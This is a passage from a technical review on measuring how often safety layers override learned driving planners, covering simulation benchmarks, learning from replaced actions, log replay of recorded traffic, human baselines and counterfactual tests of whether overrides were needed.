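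Crashes also distort the comparison, because a planner makes no more proposals after its vehicle crashes. A planner that crashes quickly may therefore record few unsafe proposals. With no filter, 904 of the 2,400 runs ended early in a collision.

Using matching seeds partly avoids this problem. If the simulator is deterministic, a planner-only run and a layered run with the same seed are identical until the first override. The feedback effect therefore doesn't alter the time to the first override or the share of runs that have one. These measures don't show how well the planner drives afterwards, so they can supplement the full override rate but not replace it.

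### Rates from recent driving simulations

Mo and colleagues measured their final planners on four one-minute drives for each of the nine combinations. At four steps a second, each combination has only 960 steps, of which the safety layer overrode between 6 (0.625%) and 41 (4.271%). With counts this small, a single awkward encounter could account for much of the difference between two combinations. Across all nine, the safety layer overrode 159 of 8,640 steps (1.84%).

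The supervisor found no acceptable command on 15 steps across all 1,188 evaluation drives, including those with earlier versions of the weights. No learning or evaluation drive ended in a collision, but when Mo and colleagues removed the acceleration term from the planner's learned preferences, one of 2,304 learning drives ended in a collision even with the supervisor on. These rates come from an unverified supervisor overseeing a numerical optimiser, so they may not apply to a neural network that produces trajectories directly.

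Zhou and colleagues tested eleven learned cruise controllers and one based on the Intelligent Driver Model. They called a run safe if the car never collided and always kept a gap of at least 3 m plus 1.5 seconds of travel, which is 25.5 m at 15 m/s. Some of their main results were:

| Filter | Steps corrected | Steps with emergency braking | Safe runs out of 2,400 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 1,001 (41.7%) |
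| Barrier filter, one vehicle model | 8.11% | 0.60% | 1,785 (74.4%) |
| Barrier filter, eight vehicle models | 8.02% | 0.73% | 2,375 (99.0%) |
| Fixed margin from calibration data | 6.51% | 0.91% | 2,133 (88.9%) |
| Adaptive margin | 6.63% | 0.95% | 2,262 (94.3%) |
| Larger fixed margin | 6.77% | 0.97% | 2,287 (95.3%) |

The two barrier filters corrected almost the same share of steps, but one kept a safe gap in nearly every run and the other failed to do so in a quarter of them. Of the five filters in the table, the one that made the fewest corrections ranked fourth on safety. The correction rate alone would have been a poor guide to which filter to use. None of these filters is formally verified.

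Tomashevskiy tested the budget-based layer on merging, highway, intersection and racetrack tasks. The planner was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-term value of each action in a short list and picks the action with the highest estimate. The same trained network drove with and without the layer. With the layer, the average collision rate over the four tasks fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069, and the rate for merging fell from 0.1119 to 0.0120.

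The merging results vary a lot around their average. In the setting with the most changeable traffic, the rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198. In two of the merging settings, the DQN's minimum distances (12.31 and 19.92) have the same digits as its collision rates (0.1231 and 0.1992), which suggests a copying error.

Tomashevskiy gives no measured override rate. The paper does have a theorem that limits how much the layer can change the planner's total reward. If the layer intervenes with probability at most η on each step, and each intervention changes that step's reward by at most Δ, the total changes by at most

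ηΔ / (1 − γ)

where γ is now the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. A reader would need a measured η to use the formula. The proof also compares the two actions from the same state and counts no reward difference on steps without an intervention. In a real closed loop, a car that yields to one lorry may then spend a minute behind it, and every later reward changes. The bound leaves out the feedback effect, so it could badly understate the cost of an override.

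The layer's proof covers only the limit on the safety cost and assumes that an acceptable fallback action always exists. It does not guarantee that the vehicle avoids collisions, and collisions still happened.

Wang's layer has a stronger theoretical basis. Its main constraints come from invariably safe states, and Wang claims that the layer is legally safe. Wang assumes zero reaction time and equal braking ability for both cars, and treats ḣ as constant within each time step. Wang acknowledges that the bound on sideways movement by other vehicles is not formally correct, but this matters only when they merge illegally. Under these assumptions, the layer counts as verified for legal safety. In the experiments, the planner with the layer caused no accidents during learning and reached its goal as often as one without it. Reaching the goal matters because a car that barely moves can also avoid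 causing accidents.

### Four ways to learn from a replaced action

Wang's planner trained with its safety layer on, which changes what a planner learns. A reinforcement-learning planner learns from stored records of its actions, their outcomes and the rewards it received. When the layer replaces an action, the developer must choose which action to record. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options.

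Suppose the planner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² towards a slower lorry, the layer brakes at 1 m/s² instead, and the resulting step earns a reward of 0.6. With a penalty of 0.5 for an override, the records would be:

| Method | What the planner records |
|---|---|
| Naive | Accelerating at 2 earned 0.6 |
| Penalty | Accelerating at 2 earned 0.1 |
| Safe action | Braking at 1 earned 0.6 |
| Both | Accelerating at 2 earned 0.1, and braking at 1 earned 0.6 |

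The naive method gives the planner credit for the layer's driving. Under replacement, the reward it learns from is

r(s, a) if action a passes the check in state s, and r_r(s) if it fails

where r_r(s) is the expected reward of the replacement. That second value doesn't depend on a, so every rejected proposal looks equally good, however dangerous it was. Projection has a similar problem. If the layer caps acceleration at 1.5 m/s² and 1.5 happens to be the best choice, requests for 1.5, 2 and 3 all earn the same reward, and nothing pushes the planner back below the cap. The override rate can stay high even though the vehicle drives well.

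The penalty should lower the override rate by discouraging proposals that the safety layer rejects. Safe-action learning accurately records what the vehicle did, but gives the planner no direct signal that its own proposal was bad. Using both methods provides both signals.

### What the benchmark found

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four methods on two control tasks, neither of which involved driving. The harder task was to steady a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane under random disturbances. All the layers were verified and used the same set of safe states. The table gives the share of steps with an override after training, for a layer that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. The five algorithms are standard reinforcement-learning methods, and the means are simple averages of the published figures.

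| Algorithm | Naive | Penalty | Safe action | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO, continuous actions | 23% | 10% | 86% | 41% |
| PPO, discrete actions | 2% | 0% | 82% | 32% |
| TD3 | 12% | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| DQN | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| SAC | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean, replacement | 8% | 6% | 36% | 17% |
| Mean, projection | 37% | 24% | 44% | 30% |

The penalty gave the lowest average override rate with both kinds of layer, and the training curves showed the same pattern. But the averages depend heavily on PPO, an on-policy algorithm designed to learn from records of its own current behaviour. Safe-action records do not fit that design because the layer chose the action. TD3, DQN and SAC are off-policy and can learn from actions they did not choose. For TD3 with replacement, safe-action learning produced about half as many overrides as the penalty. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the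 penalty where possible and safe-action learning only with off-policy algorithms.

The choice of replacement also affected how often the layer overrode the planners. With naive learning, discrete PPO had an override rate of 2% when replacements were random and 41% when they came from a competent failsafe controller. The rate rose from 5% to 17% for SAC but fell from 12% to 5% for TD3. Random replacements often spoil the task, so they may act as a natural penalty, which a good failsafe controller removes. Discrete PPO's average reward was nevertheless lower with the failsafe controller than with random replacements. Safety layers for driving nearly always use a purpose-built fallback, so the failsafe results may be more relevant. Adding a penalty also reduced the override rate with failsafe replacements, to 1% for discrete PPO and 4% for SAC.

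It is uncertain how far these results apply to driving. Krasowski and colleagues argue that they are likely to transfer because engineers often check complex systems with simpler models. That argument seems more convincing for the safety guarantee than for the ranking of learning methods, which changed between algorithms even within one drone task. On the easier pendulum-balancing task, nearly every version had an override rate of about zero.

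A learned component can also hide overrides from the count. Krasowski and colleagues describe a design by Cheng and colleagues, tested on car following, in which a neural network predicts the safety layer's correction and applies it to the planner's proposed action before the layer checks the result. The adjusted action is often already safe, so the layer doesn't need to change it. If the log starts after this adjustment, the measured override rate falls even though the original planner is no better. The tester should log the action both before and after the adjustment.

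### Removing the layer after training

In the benchmark, the planners trained with a layer kept it during the final tests, so those results do not show how they would behave without it. The learning rules give some reasons for concern. A naive learner may have settled on dangerous proposals because the layer always turned them into harmless actions, and without the layer the vehicle would carry them out. A safe-action learner has good data on safe actions but none on what its rejected proposals would have done, so its estimates for those proposals are guesses.

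A planner trained with a penalty has learned to avoid proposals that the layer rejects, so it should probably cope best of the four. But it has trained only in situations that the layer allowed. If a mistake takes it too close to another car, it may never have encountered anything similar. It has also learned from the layer's rejections rather than from the consequences of a crash, so if a rule-based layer fails to detect a hazard, the penalty will not teach the planner to avoid it.

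A low override rate with the safety layer on is therefore weak evidence that the planner would be safe without it. Running the frozen planner alone on the same seeds tests this directly.

### When a penalty produces timid driving

A planner can avoid override penalties by making better decisions. It can also avoid them by doing very little. Suppose a planner earns 10 points for merging onto a motorway and loses 0.2 for each second it waits. A bold version waits 5 seconds and has two overridden cycles per merge on average, while a timid one waits 30 seconds for an enormous gap and has none. With a penalty p for each overridden cycle, their scores are

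bold: 10 − 1 − 2p = 9 − 2p

timid: 10 − 6 = 4

When p is above 2.5, the timid version scores higher, so training would favour it. The override rate would then fall to zero, although the planner would be no better at judging gaps.

Mo and colleagues' results show how strongly driving style can affect the rate, even though their planner paid no penalty for overrides. One simulated passenger, Alice, cared only about speed. Bob wanted a balance of speed and comfort, and Zoey liked speed until she began to feel sick. Averaging each passenger's three final planners gives:

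| Passenger | Mean speed | Typical acceleration | Override time share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bob | 17.2 m/s | 0.36 m/s² | 1.0% |
| Zoey | 18.9 m/s | 0.57 m/s² | 1.9% |
| Alice | 19.6 m/s | 0.75 m/s² | 2.6% |

Bob's planners drove 12% slower than Alice's and had fewer than half the overrides. The code and the supervisor were the same for all three, and only the learned preferences and the passengers' responses differed. Twelve short drives per passenger are too few to make the exact ratio reliable, but the pattern makes sense. A planner penalized for overrides could also reduce them just by slowing down.

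Mean speed and journey time are therefore the most obvious measures to report alongside the override rate. In the merging example, the wait rises from 5 to 30 seconds as the overrides disappear, so reporting both figures would reveal the problem at once. The share of runs that reach their goal within a time limit shows which planners hardly move. The tester can also record how many usable gaps the planner did not use when merging, and how far it stays behind the car ahead when following.

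Reporting the task reward without the penalty, as Krasowski and colleagues do, also helps. If the override rate falls and this reward holds steady or rises, the planner has probably improved. If both fall, it may have given up performance to avoid overrides. With a failsafe controller, adding the penalty cut continuous PPO's override rate from 27% to 8%, but the average reward worsened slightly, from −0.27 to −0.31. The results varied too much between episodes for that difference to mean much on its own.

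Collisions and near misses need to be measured independently of the safety layer's own check. Otherwise, a planner could learn to exploit a gap in a rule-based layer, and the falling override rate would look like progress.

It is best to set limits on the companion measures before seeing the results. Zhou and colleagues did this when they tried to make their filter smoother by penalising sudden changes in its output. They would accept a version only if it cut jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) by at least 10%, had no collisions, lowered the share of safe runs by no more than one percentage point, and kept its speed and gap errors within 5% of the original. The strongest penalty cut jerk by 70%, but it more than doubled the gap error and reduced safe runs from 320 to 296 out of 360. None of the three versions met every condition, so the team kept the original filter.

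## Measuring overrides in recorded traffic

Recordings of real traffic contain behaviour that scripted scenarios tend to leave out, such as a car turning into a car park that is missing from the map. Developers can also run each new version of their software on the same recordings. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, cite an estimate that an automated vehicle would need 440 million km of test driving to show with 95% confidence that it performs better than humans. Developers would have to repeat that driving after every major software change.

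With a recording, a tester can either check the planner's proposals at the recorded states without driving them, or let the vehicle drive them while the other road users repeat their recorded motion. The two procedures can give very different override rates for the same planner and safety layer.

### Checking proposals at recorded states

At each moment, the recording supplies the position and speed of the car and of everything its sensors detected. The tester gives these to the planner, passes its proposal to the safety layer, logs whether the layer rejects it, and then discards the proposal. In the next cycle, the car is wherever the recorded driver took it. Because the car never executes the planner's proposals, the result is a plan rejection rate.

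This procedure tests every planner in exactly the same situations, and the other road users behave realistically because they were reacting to a real car. But the situations are the ones the human driver got into, so in the formula Σ d(s) · p(s) for the rejection rate, p(s) describes the planner but d(s) still describes the driver.

This can hide a serious fault. Suppose a planner fails to detect parked vans and always proposes to continue at the current speed. The recorded driver approaches a van at 10 m/s, starts braking gently 40 m away and stops 2 m short of it. With braking at 5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 s, a car at 10 m/s needs 13 m to stop, so a fail-safe layer finds an emergency stop for the first proposals and accepts them. Later proposals also pass because the driver has already slowed down. The rejection rate is zero, although the planner would have driven the car into the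 van if nothing had stopped it.

Recorded traffic can also make the override count too high. If the recorded driver follows another car so closely that no emergency manoeuvre would work, the safety layer rejects every proposal from that position, even one that brakes at once. Those rejections count against a planner even if it would never have followed so closely.

### Driving among replayed road users

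In log replay, the tested vehicle starts at a recorded state and then drives itself. The planner that cannot see vans would now continue at 10 m/s until the layer stopped the car, and the log would contain an override. This procedure can therefore measure overrides, how long they last and what the planner does afterwards.

The best-known artefact is a false rear-end collision, which occurs because the replayed car behind cannot react. Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s with a gap of 20 m, and the layer brakes the tested vehicle at 4 m/s² for 2 seconds. Its speed falls to 7 m/s and the gap shrinks to 12 m. The replayed car continues at 15 m/s and hits the tested vehicle 1.5 seconds later. A real driver who reacted after 1 second and braked equally hard would have ended up 12 m behind.

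Counting this rear-end collision would make the override look harmful when it may have been sensible. But ignoring all rear-end collisions would miss cases where the layer brakes so abruptly that even an attentive driver would hit the car. A tester could instead calculate whether a following driver with a stated reaction time and braking ability would have stopped in time, and count the collision only if that driver would still have hit the car.

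The artefact can also raise the override rate. A layer that predicts only legal behaviour usually assumes that the car behind will keep a safe distance. Pek and colleagues drop such an assumption for any road user who violates it. A replayed follower that gets too close to a slowing vehicle appears to break the rule, so the layer may predict a wider range of motion for that follower and reject proposals it would otherwise have accepted.

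Replay can also make driving look too easy. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car merge, the replayed driver slows down at the same moment whatever the tested planner does. These problems generally grow as the tested vehicle moves away from the recorded path, so it helps to log its distance from the recorded position at each override. Using a reactive driving model for the following vehicles removes the rear-end artefact but makes the test partly a simulation.

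A car's own sensors record only what is visible from the car's position, so a tested vehicle that takes a different path may need information about areas the recording doesn't cover. Drone recordings, such as the highD data set of traffic on German motorways, avoid much of this problem.

### Three replayed scenes from Munich

Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, drove a simulated vehicle through three recorded scenes from the Munich area. The safety layer was the verified one Pek developed with Althoff. The main planner, which was not learned, optimised each trajectory against the most likely motion of the surrounding traffic and replanned every 0.6 seconds.

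In the first scene, the vehicle had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. From 2.4 to 5.4 seconds into the scene, the layer classified the turn as unsafe and prepared to stop the vehicle at the junction. It accepted the turn once a cyclist had passed. In the second scene, the vehicle changed lanes in dense traffic. The layer had a swerve back into the original lane ready but never had to use it.

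In the third scene, a pedestrian looking at his phone suddenly crossed the road. The layer overrode the planner in the second, third and fourth cycles, slowing the vehicle. From the fifth cycle, the planner predicted that the pedestrian would cross and reacted by itself. A check at recorded states could have shown the rejections, but not how the vehicle slowed and then returned to the planner's control.

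Three scenes are far too few for an override rate, but they illustrate two problems with replay. In the lane change, the vehicle merged in front of another approaching from behind. The replay cannot show whether the driver behind would have made room or closed the gap.

Pek's layer normally assumes that pedestrians will not cross illegally in front of passing vehicles. In the pedestrian scene, Pek removed this assumption for the pedestrian in advance, and suggests that a separate prediction module could make such decisions. Anyone with a recording can check who will step into the road, so a fair test requires the tester to set a rule before the replay for when to remove such assumptions.

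### Pek and Althoff's urban drives

Pek and Althoff measured the intervention rate in recorded urban traffic by checking motion at recorded states after the drives. They list this rate as one of their paper's contributions.

Pek explains that no planner, learned or otherwise, was available, so each check derived the intended motion by holding the human driver's current control input constant for 6 seconds. The driver knew about the safety layer and was asked to drive as normally as possible, but received no feedback from it.

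The team drove a BMW 7-series four times along a 17 km route between Munich and Unterschleißheim on the afternoon of 13 March 2019. The drives were in commuter traffic and took 23 minutes on average. Speed limits ranged from 30 km/h in built-up areas to 100 km/h on country roads, and the driver had the right of way on most of the route.

The vehicle updated its model of the surroundings about five times a second. At each check, the layer looked for a fail-safe trajectory lasting 5 seconds. Pek lists a maximum acceleration of 8 m/s² for other vehicles in this study, a more cautious assumption than the 5 m/s² in the test-track experiments. The prediction also placed phantom road users at the edge of the sensors' view, in case something was approaching from out of sight.

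Pek and Althoff published results for only the drive with the most rejections. In that drive, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) were rejections. At 4.7 checks a second, they add up to about 21 seconds of the 21-minute drive. The share of successful checks is 98.55% in Pek's thesis but 98.36% in the paper, which matches the counts.

The researchers examined every rejection by hand and judged whether the situation was really unsafe:

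| Cause | Rejected checks | Their judgement |
|---|---:|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the lane | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | unjustified |
| Solver failed to find a trajectory | 14 | unjustified |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | unjustified |

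The largest group of rejections occurred because the layer had no right-of-way rules, so it predicted that other vehicles might turn in front of the BMW when the law required them to wait. Pek attributes half of all rejections to these missing rules, but the table gives 33 out of 101, or about a third.

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff have since formalised German rules for junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither, and tested them on recorded traffic. Adding such rules to the layer may be difficult because right-of-way rules, as Pek notes, depend on where each road user, including the automated vehicle, intends to go.

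All seven map-related rejections came from one vehicle entering a car park. Once the vehicle had left the mapped area, the layer could no longer limit its prediction to particular lanes and predicted that the vehicle could drive almost anywhere. The three pedestrian rejections also came from a single situation. There were therefore fewer than 101 separate events, but the published table gives only the number of checks.

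### Was the layer overly conservative?

Pek and Althoff conclude that their method does not make the vehicle overly conservative. They point to the low rate and short duration of the unjustified interventions. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds, and they say passengers would not immediately have noticed it.

That last claim seems doubtful. Pek reports that the vehicle would have slowed from 13.61 to 8.89 m/s in that time, a reduction of 35%, slightly more than the 30% in the paper. Most passengers would probably feel the average braking this requires, 2.7 m/s², which is more than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

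The evidence for a quick recovery is also weaker than it sounds. The layer never braked the car, so "recovery" means it accepted the driver's motion again at a later recorded state. If the car had braked steadily for 1.75 seconds, it would have been about 4 m further back and 4.7 m/s slower than in the recording. The test did not check whether recovery would have been as quick from there.

The rate does support the narrower conclusion that, on this route, the layer would rarely have overridden an ordinary driver, even in dense traffic and on the worst of the four drives. A learned planner could have a much higher or lower rate, because it would make different proposals.

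### Human drivers as a baseline

Because a person was driving, the 1.64% can serve as a human baseline. This is the rate at which a safety layer would object to people who did not crash:

human baseline = recorded human moments that fail the check / all recorded human moments checked

A baseline helps readers interpret a planner's rejection rate. A 5% rate looks poor if the same layer rejects 1% of human driving on the same roads, and fairly good if it rejects 10%.

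Several studies provide partial baselines by testing individual traffic rules on much larger groups of drivers. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated German road law into temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "always" and "until". They then checked whether vehicles followed these rules in two merging scenes, one from Germany and one from a Chinese highway. Both scenes came from INTERACTION, a public set of recordings that focuses on dense traffic. The study did not test any safety layer.

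Drivers in the German scene followed the vehicle ahead at less than the safe distance about 8% of the time, compared with about 4% in the Chinese scene. In both scenes, roughly one lane change in four left too little space for the vehicle behind.

The lane-change result depends heavily on the denominator. Dividing the violations by the total recorded time gives a figure close to zero, because the rule applies only at the instant a vehicle crosses the lane boundary. Dividing by the number of times the rule applied gives about 25%. Esterle and colleagues prefer the second measure, which works like the encounter share.

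*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applied a safe-distance rule to 14.3 million data points from the Waymo Open Motion data set. More than half of the drivers followed the rule strictly, and most of the others deviated from it only slightly. The overall conformity score was 0.867, where 1 means strict compliance. The score accounts for how far drivers deviated from the rule, so it does not mean they broke it 13.3% of the time.

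| Recordings | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drive near Munich, Pek and Althoff | Verified fail-safe layer | 1.64% of checks failed |
| German merge, Esterle and colleagues | Safe distance ahead | Broken about 8% of the time |
| Chinese merge, Esterle and colleagues | Safe distance ahead | Broken about 4% of the time |
| Both merges, Esterle and colleagues | Safe distance behind when changing lanes | Broken in about 25% of lane changes |
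| Waymo data, *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* | Safe distance | Over half of drivers fully compliant |

The BMW study covered a whole commute, while the two merging scenes contain traffic in which drivers get close to each other. The BMW layer could also accept a short gap if the car had room to swerve. These figures therefore do not show that the Munich driver was more careful than the others.

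Errors in the recordings can also raise a baseline. The Waymo analysis found an unexpected rise in the number of drivers with the lowest conformity scores. It also found perception errors that its general-purpose filtering had not removed. If a recording puts a vehicle 2 m too close to its neighbour, the check may attribute the tracking error to the driver.

### How the safe-distance formula changes the baseline

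The assumed reaction time has a large effect on how many drivers pass. Esterle and colleagues set it to 1 second and found many more violations than an earlier study of the same rule. They attribute the difference to including the reaction time. Pek and Althoff's layer allows only 0.3 seconds.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applied the distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to the highD recordings. The RSS distance for a car following another is

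d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

where v and v_f are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and ρ is the reaction time. The formula assumes that the follower accelerates at a until it reacts and then brakes at b_min, while the leader brakes at b_max. The highD study used ρ = 0.6 s, a = 5 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². It chose b_min so that the result roughly matched a German rule of thumb, under which the safe gap in metres is half the speed in km/h.

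For two cars travelling at 100 km/h, the required gap varies widely:

| Rule | Required gap |
|---|---:|
| Equal braking, 0.3 s reaction time | 8 m |
| Equal braking, 1 s reaction time | 28 m |
| RSS with the highD study's values | 48 m |
| Half the speed in km/h | 50 m |
| RSS with a 1 s reaction time, other values unchanged | 72 m |

A driver who stays 40 m behind the car ahead passes the first two checks and fails the other three. A published baseline is therefore hard to interpret without the formula and all its constants.

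The check must also cover the right pairs of vehicles. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) describes a situation as dangerous under RSS only if both the distance along the road and the sideways distance are too short. A script that tested only the distance along the road would flag cars passing safely in the next lane.

Selecting the recordings can distort the rate further. The highD study collected pairs of cars that broke the RSS distance at some point, then kept only recordings in which the danger arose partway through. This suited its purpose of testing definitions of critical scenarios, but a violation rate from those recordings would not be a human baseline, because the selection removed the drivers who always kept their distance.

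Typical driving behaviour is not enough to estimate a baseline either. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) compared four data sets and found median speeds of about 6 to 7 m/s and median gaps of 18 to 30 m. If two cars are travelling at 7 m/s and brake equally hard, a follower with a 1-second reaction time needs a gap of only 7 m. Most moments would probably pass such a check, so the baseline depends on the minority with unusually short gaps, which medians do not describe.

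### What a high human baseline means

A high baseline shows that the layer would often override ordinary driving, but it does not prove that the layer is wrong. A safe-distance rule protects against the car ahead braking hard, which rarely happens, so people can follow too closely for years without a collision. A short recording without a crash is therefore weak evidence that the gaps in it were safe.

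A high baseline may also reflect faults in the layer rather than reckless driving. More than half of the rejections on the Munich drive came from missing rules, solver failures and an incomplete map. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a violation rate close to 100% would probably indicate a mistake in the formalised rule, and their tests on recordings helped them find errors in their definitions. Running a new layer on human driving before connecting it to a planner is an easy way to find such problems.

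A high baseline can indicate a practical problem even if the layer is correct. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the safe following distance on an icy hill is very different from that on a flat, dry road. People would probably not want to use a vehicle that always kept the worst-case distance. A high baseline on dry roads may mean that the layer's constants were set for much worse conditions.

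One response is to fit the layer to human behaviour. Huang, Elli and colleagues, in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, propose a method for calibrating RSS with recordings of everyday driving. If a developer chooses the constants so that most recorded drivers pass, a low baseline on those recordings is expected, so the developer needs to measure it again on other drivers and roads. Calibration may also make the layer accept tailgating because many people do it.

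When comparing a planner with the baseline, it helps to match individual moments. Suppose a layer checks 10,000 recorded states and rejects the human's motion in 800 and the planner's proposal in 900. The overall rates, 8% and 9%, look similar. The matched results might be:

| | Human's motion passes | Human's motion fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planner's proposal passes | 9,000 | 100 |
| Planner's proposal fails | 200 | 700 |

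In many of the 700 shared failures, the driver may already have been in a position from which no proposal could pass. The 200 moments at which only the planner failed are the best place to start looking for faults in the planner, because the recorded driver's motion shows that an acceptable option existed.

A low baseline can also mislead, since a layer that accepted every proposal would have a baseline of zero. Ordinary recordings contain very few crashes, so they can show how often a layer rejects normal driving but not how reliably it catches dangerous proposals. To measure that, a tester has to add proposals known to be dangerous and count how many the layer rejects in time.

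## Separating necessary overrides from needless ones

An override rate of 5% may mean that the planner often proposes dangerous actions or that the safety layer often rejects harmless ones. A developer should retrain the planner in the first case and loosen the layer in the second, so confusing the two could make the vehicle worse. Faulty perception, hard scenarios and a planner not tuned to the layer's limits can also produce a high rate.

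### A test for each cause

In simulation, a tester can change one thing at a time and rerun the same seeds:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | Use a stronger planner with the same layer | The rate falls and the vehicle still makes good progress |
| Cautious layer | Loosen the layer or give it more fallbacks | The rate falls and collisions don't rise |
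| Faulty perception | Supply exact positions from the simulator | The rate falls |
| Hard scenarios | Try several planners, and a run that brakes from the start | Every planner has a high rate, and even immediate braking often fails |
| Planner not fitted to the layer | Tell the planner which limit it broke and ask again | The second proposal usually passes |

Different safety layers can override the same controller at very different rates. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) compares two methods of building a safety layer, Aegis and the older VRL, around the same neural controllers. In one task, the controller had to keep a simulated car, moving at constant speed, within 1.5 m of the centreline. Without a layer, it failed in 60 of 1,000 runs. Both layers prevented every failure, but VRL's intervened 292 times and Aegis's 139 times.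 Aegis proves its backup controller safe on a fitted linear model, but it tunes the switching threshold using trial runs, so the layer as a whole is not verified.

The intervention rate also depends on the criterion for stepping in. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) describes driving simulations in which a teacher policy could take over from a student policy during training. The intervention rate stayed high when the teacher took over every time the two chose different actions, but it dropped quickly when the teacher took over only if its own action had a higher estimated value. In one scene where the student tried to overtake the car ahead, the action-based rule made it stay behind, while the value-based rule let it pass.

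A layer may also reject a good plan because it has only one fallback. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy Library CBF* that such a layer can become needlessly restrictive when its fallback would fail but a different manoeuvre would work. Their filter simulates a library of fallbacks and needs only one of them to stay safe over the period it checks. Adding a swerve to a layer that can only brake is therefore a useful test for excess caution.

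Two tests can help identify perception errors. The first gives the safety layer exact obstacle positions. If the override rate falls, the layer was probably reacting to phantom obstacles. The second gives the planner exact positions. If the rate falls, the planner was probably missing real obstacles. A proof about perception may cover only one of these errors. The detector in Bansal, Kim and colleagues' *Perception Simplex* (2022) has a proven limit on which obstacles it can miss, but the proof does not cover the steps that reduce false detections, so it is little help in predicting how often the car will brake for phantom obstacles.

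If every planner has a high override rate, the scenarios may be hard or the safety layer may be cautious. Bansal and colleagues included runs in which the car braked from the first moment, as a best case for avoiding a collision. If the car still crashes in those runs, the collision may have been unavoidable, although swerving might have worked. *XMind* (2026) cites work by Nishiyama and colleagues that uses simulated alternatives to separate avoidable planner failures from unavoidable ones. A human baseline on the same scenes gives another comparison.

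The last cause is a mismatch between the safety layer and the planner, even though each may be reasonable on its own. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) treats a high intervention rate as a sign of this mismatch. For example, if a developer updates the layer because the vehicle now carries a heavy load and needs longer to stop, but doesn't retrain the planner, the rate will rise even though the planner hasn't gotten worse.

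Training the planner with the safety layer on does not guarantee that the two will fit well, because the planner may learn to rely on the layer. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) explains that this tends to happen when nothing limits how often the layer can take over. If retraining with a penalty for overrides lowers the override rate without slowing the vehicle, poor fit was probably part of the problem.

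Overrides can have several causes at once, and SafetyNet, for example, lists several for its own. To find out which individual overrides prevented harm, a tester has to see what would have happened without them.

### Branching the simulation at each override

The procedure has five steps:

1. At the start of each override episode, save the complete state of the simulation, including the other road users, the planner's memory and the random-number generator.
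2. Start a copy with the safety layer off, so that the vehicle executes the refused proposal and then whatever the planner proposes next.
3. Run the copy long enough for the hazard to develop.
4. Record any collision or violation of a fixed list of traffic rules.
5. Repeat from the same saved state with different assumptions about how other road users react.

An override is necessary if every copy ends in a collision or violation, and needless if none does. If only some do, it is undecided.

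The layer has to stay off in the copy. Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 10 m/s and the layer brakes for 20 cycles of 0.1 seconds. Cancelling one of those cycles delays the braking by 0.1 seconds and adds at most 1 m to the stopping distance. If the car would have stopped 2 m short of the van, it still stops in time whichever cycle the tester cancels. Testing each override this way would make all 20 look needless, although together they prevented a crash.

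Running the planner with the layer off is the right test of whether the override was needed, because the planner may correct its own mistake a moment later. Executing the refused trajectory to its end only tests whether that particular plan was dangerous.

If the copy ends too soon, a necessary override will look needless. Zhou and colleagues, for example, let each of their main cruise-control runs last up to 50 seconds.

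The rules in step 4 should not include the layer's own safe-distance formula, or almost any override triggered by a short gap will count as necessary.

Waymo has used a similar method on real drives. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations of what would have happened in the seconds after a trained operator took control if the operator had not intervened. Waymo considers these simulations potentially much more realistic than fully synthetic scenarios because they start from the recorded behaviour of the vehicle and the surrounding traffic.

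Separating necessary overrides from needless ones is difficult because the tester must predict how other people would have reacted without the override. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls this prediction critical to knowing whether a collision would have happened. If the planned path merges 12 m in front of another car, that car's driver may slow down if attentive or hit the vehicle if distracted. The tester should leave such a case undecided unless there is good evidence about how drivers behave there.

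Suppose branching classifies the 24 override episodes in the earlier invented log as 4 necessary, 14 needless and 6 undecided. The needless share is then between 58% (14/24) and 83% (20/24), depending on how many of the undecided cases were needless. Leaving out the undecided cases would give 78% (14/18) and hide this uncertainty.

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* points out that counting crashes in a planner-only run does not give the number of necessary overrides, because overrides change which situations the planner faces next. The copies therefore have to start from the run with the layer on. The paper uses a similar definition of a necessary intervention and reports that the share of interventions that were necessary averaged 10.2% higher for Aegis than for VRL.

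The logged reason for each override still matters, because a mistaken override can prevent a crash. In some Perception Simplex runs, a false detection made the car brake early, which gave it extra room to stop for a real obstacle. Branching would correctly classify such an override as necessary, but the detector would need fixing anyway.

### The case for refusing plans that usually end well

A defender of worst-case layers could object that this procedure uses the wrong standard. A verified layer protects against everything its assumptions allow, such as the car ahead braking as hard as it can. If that happens once in 10,000 close approaches, about 9,999 of every 10,000 copies will end well. The override was still justified, because the exception couldn't be predicted.

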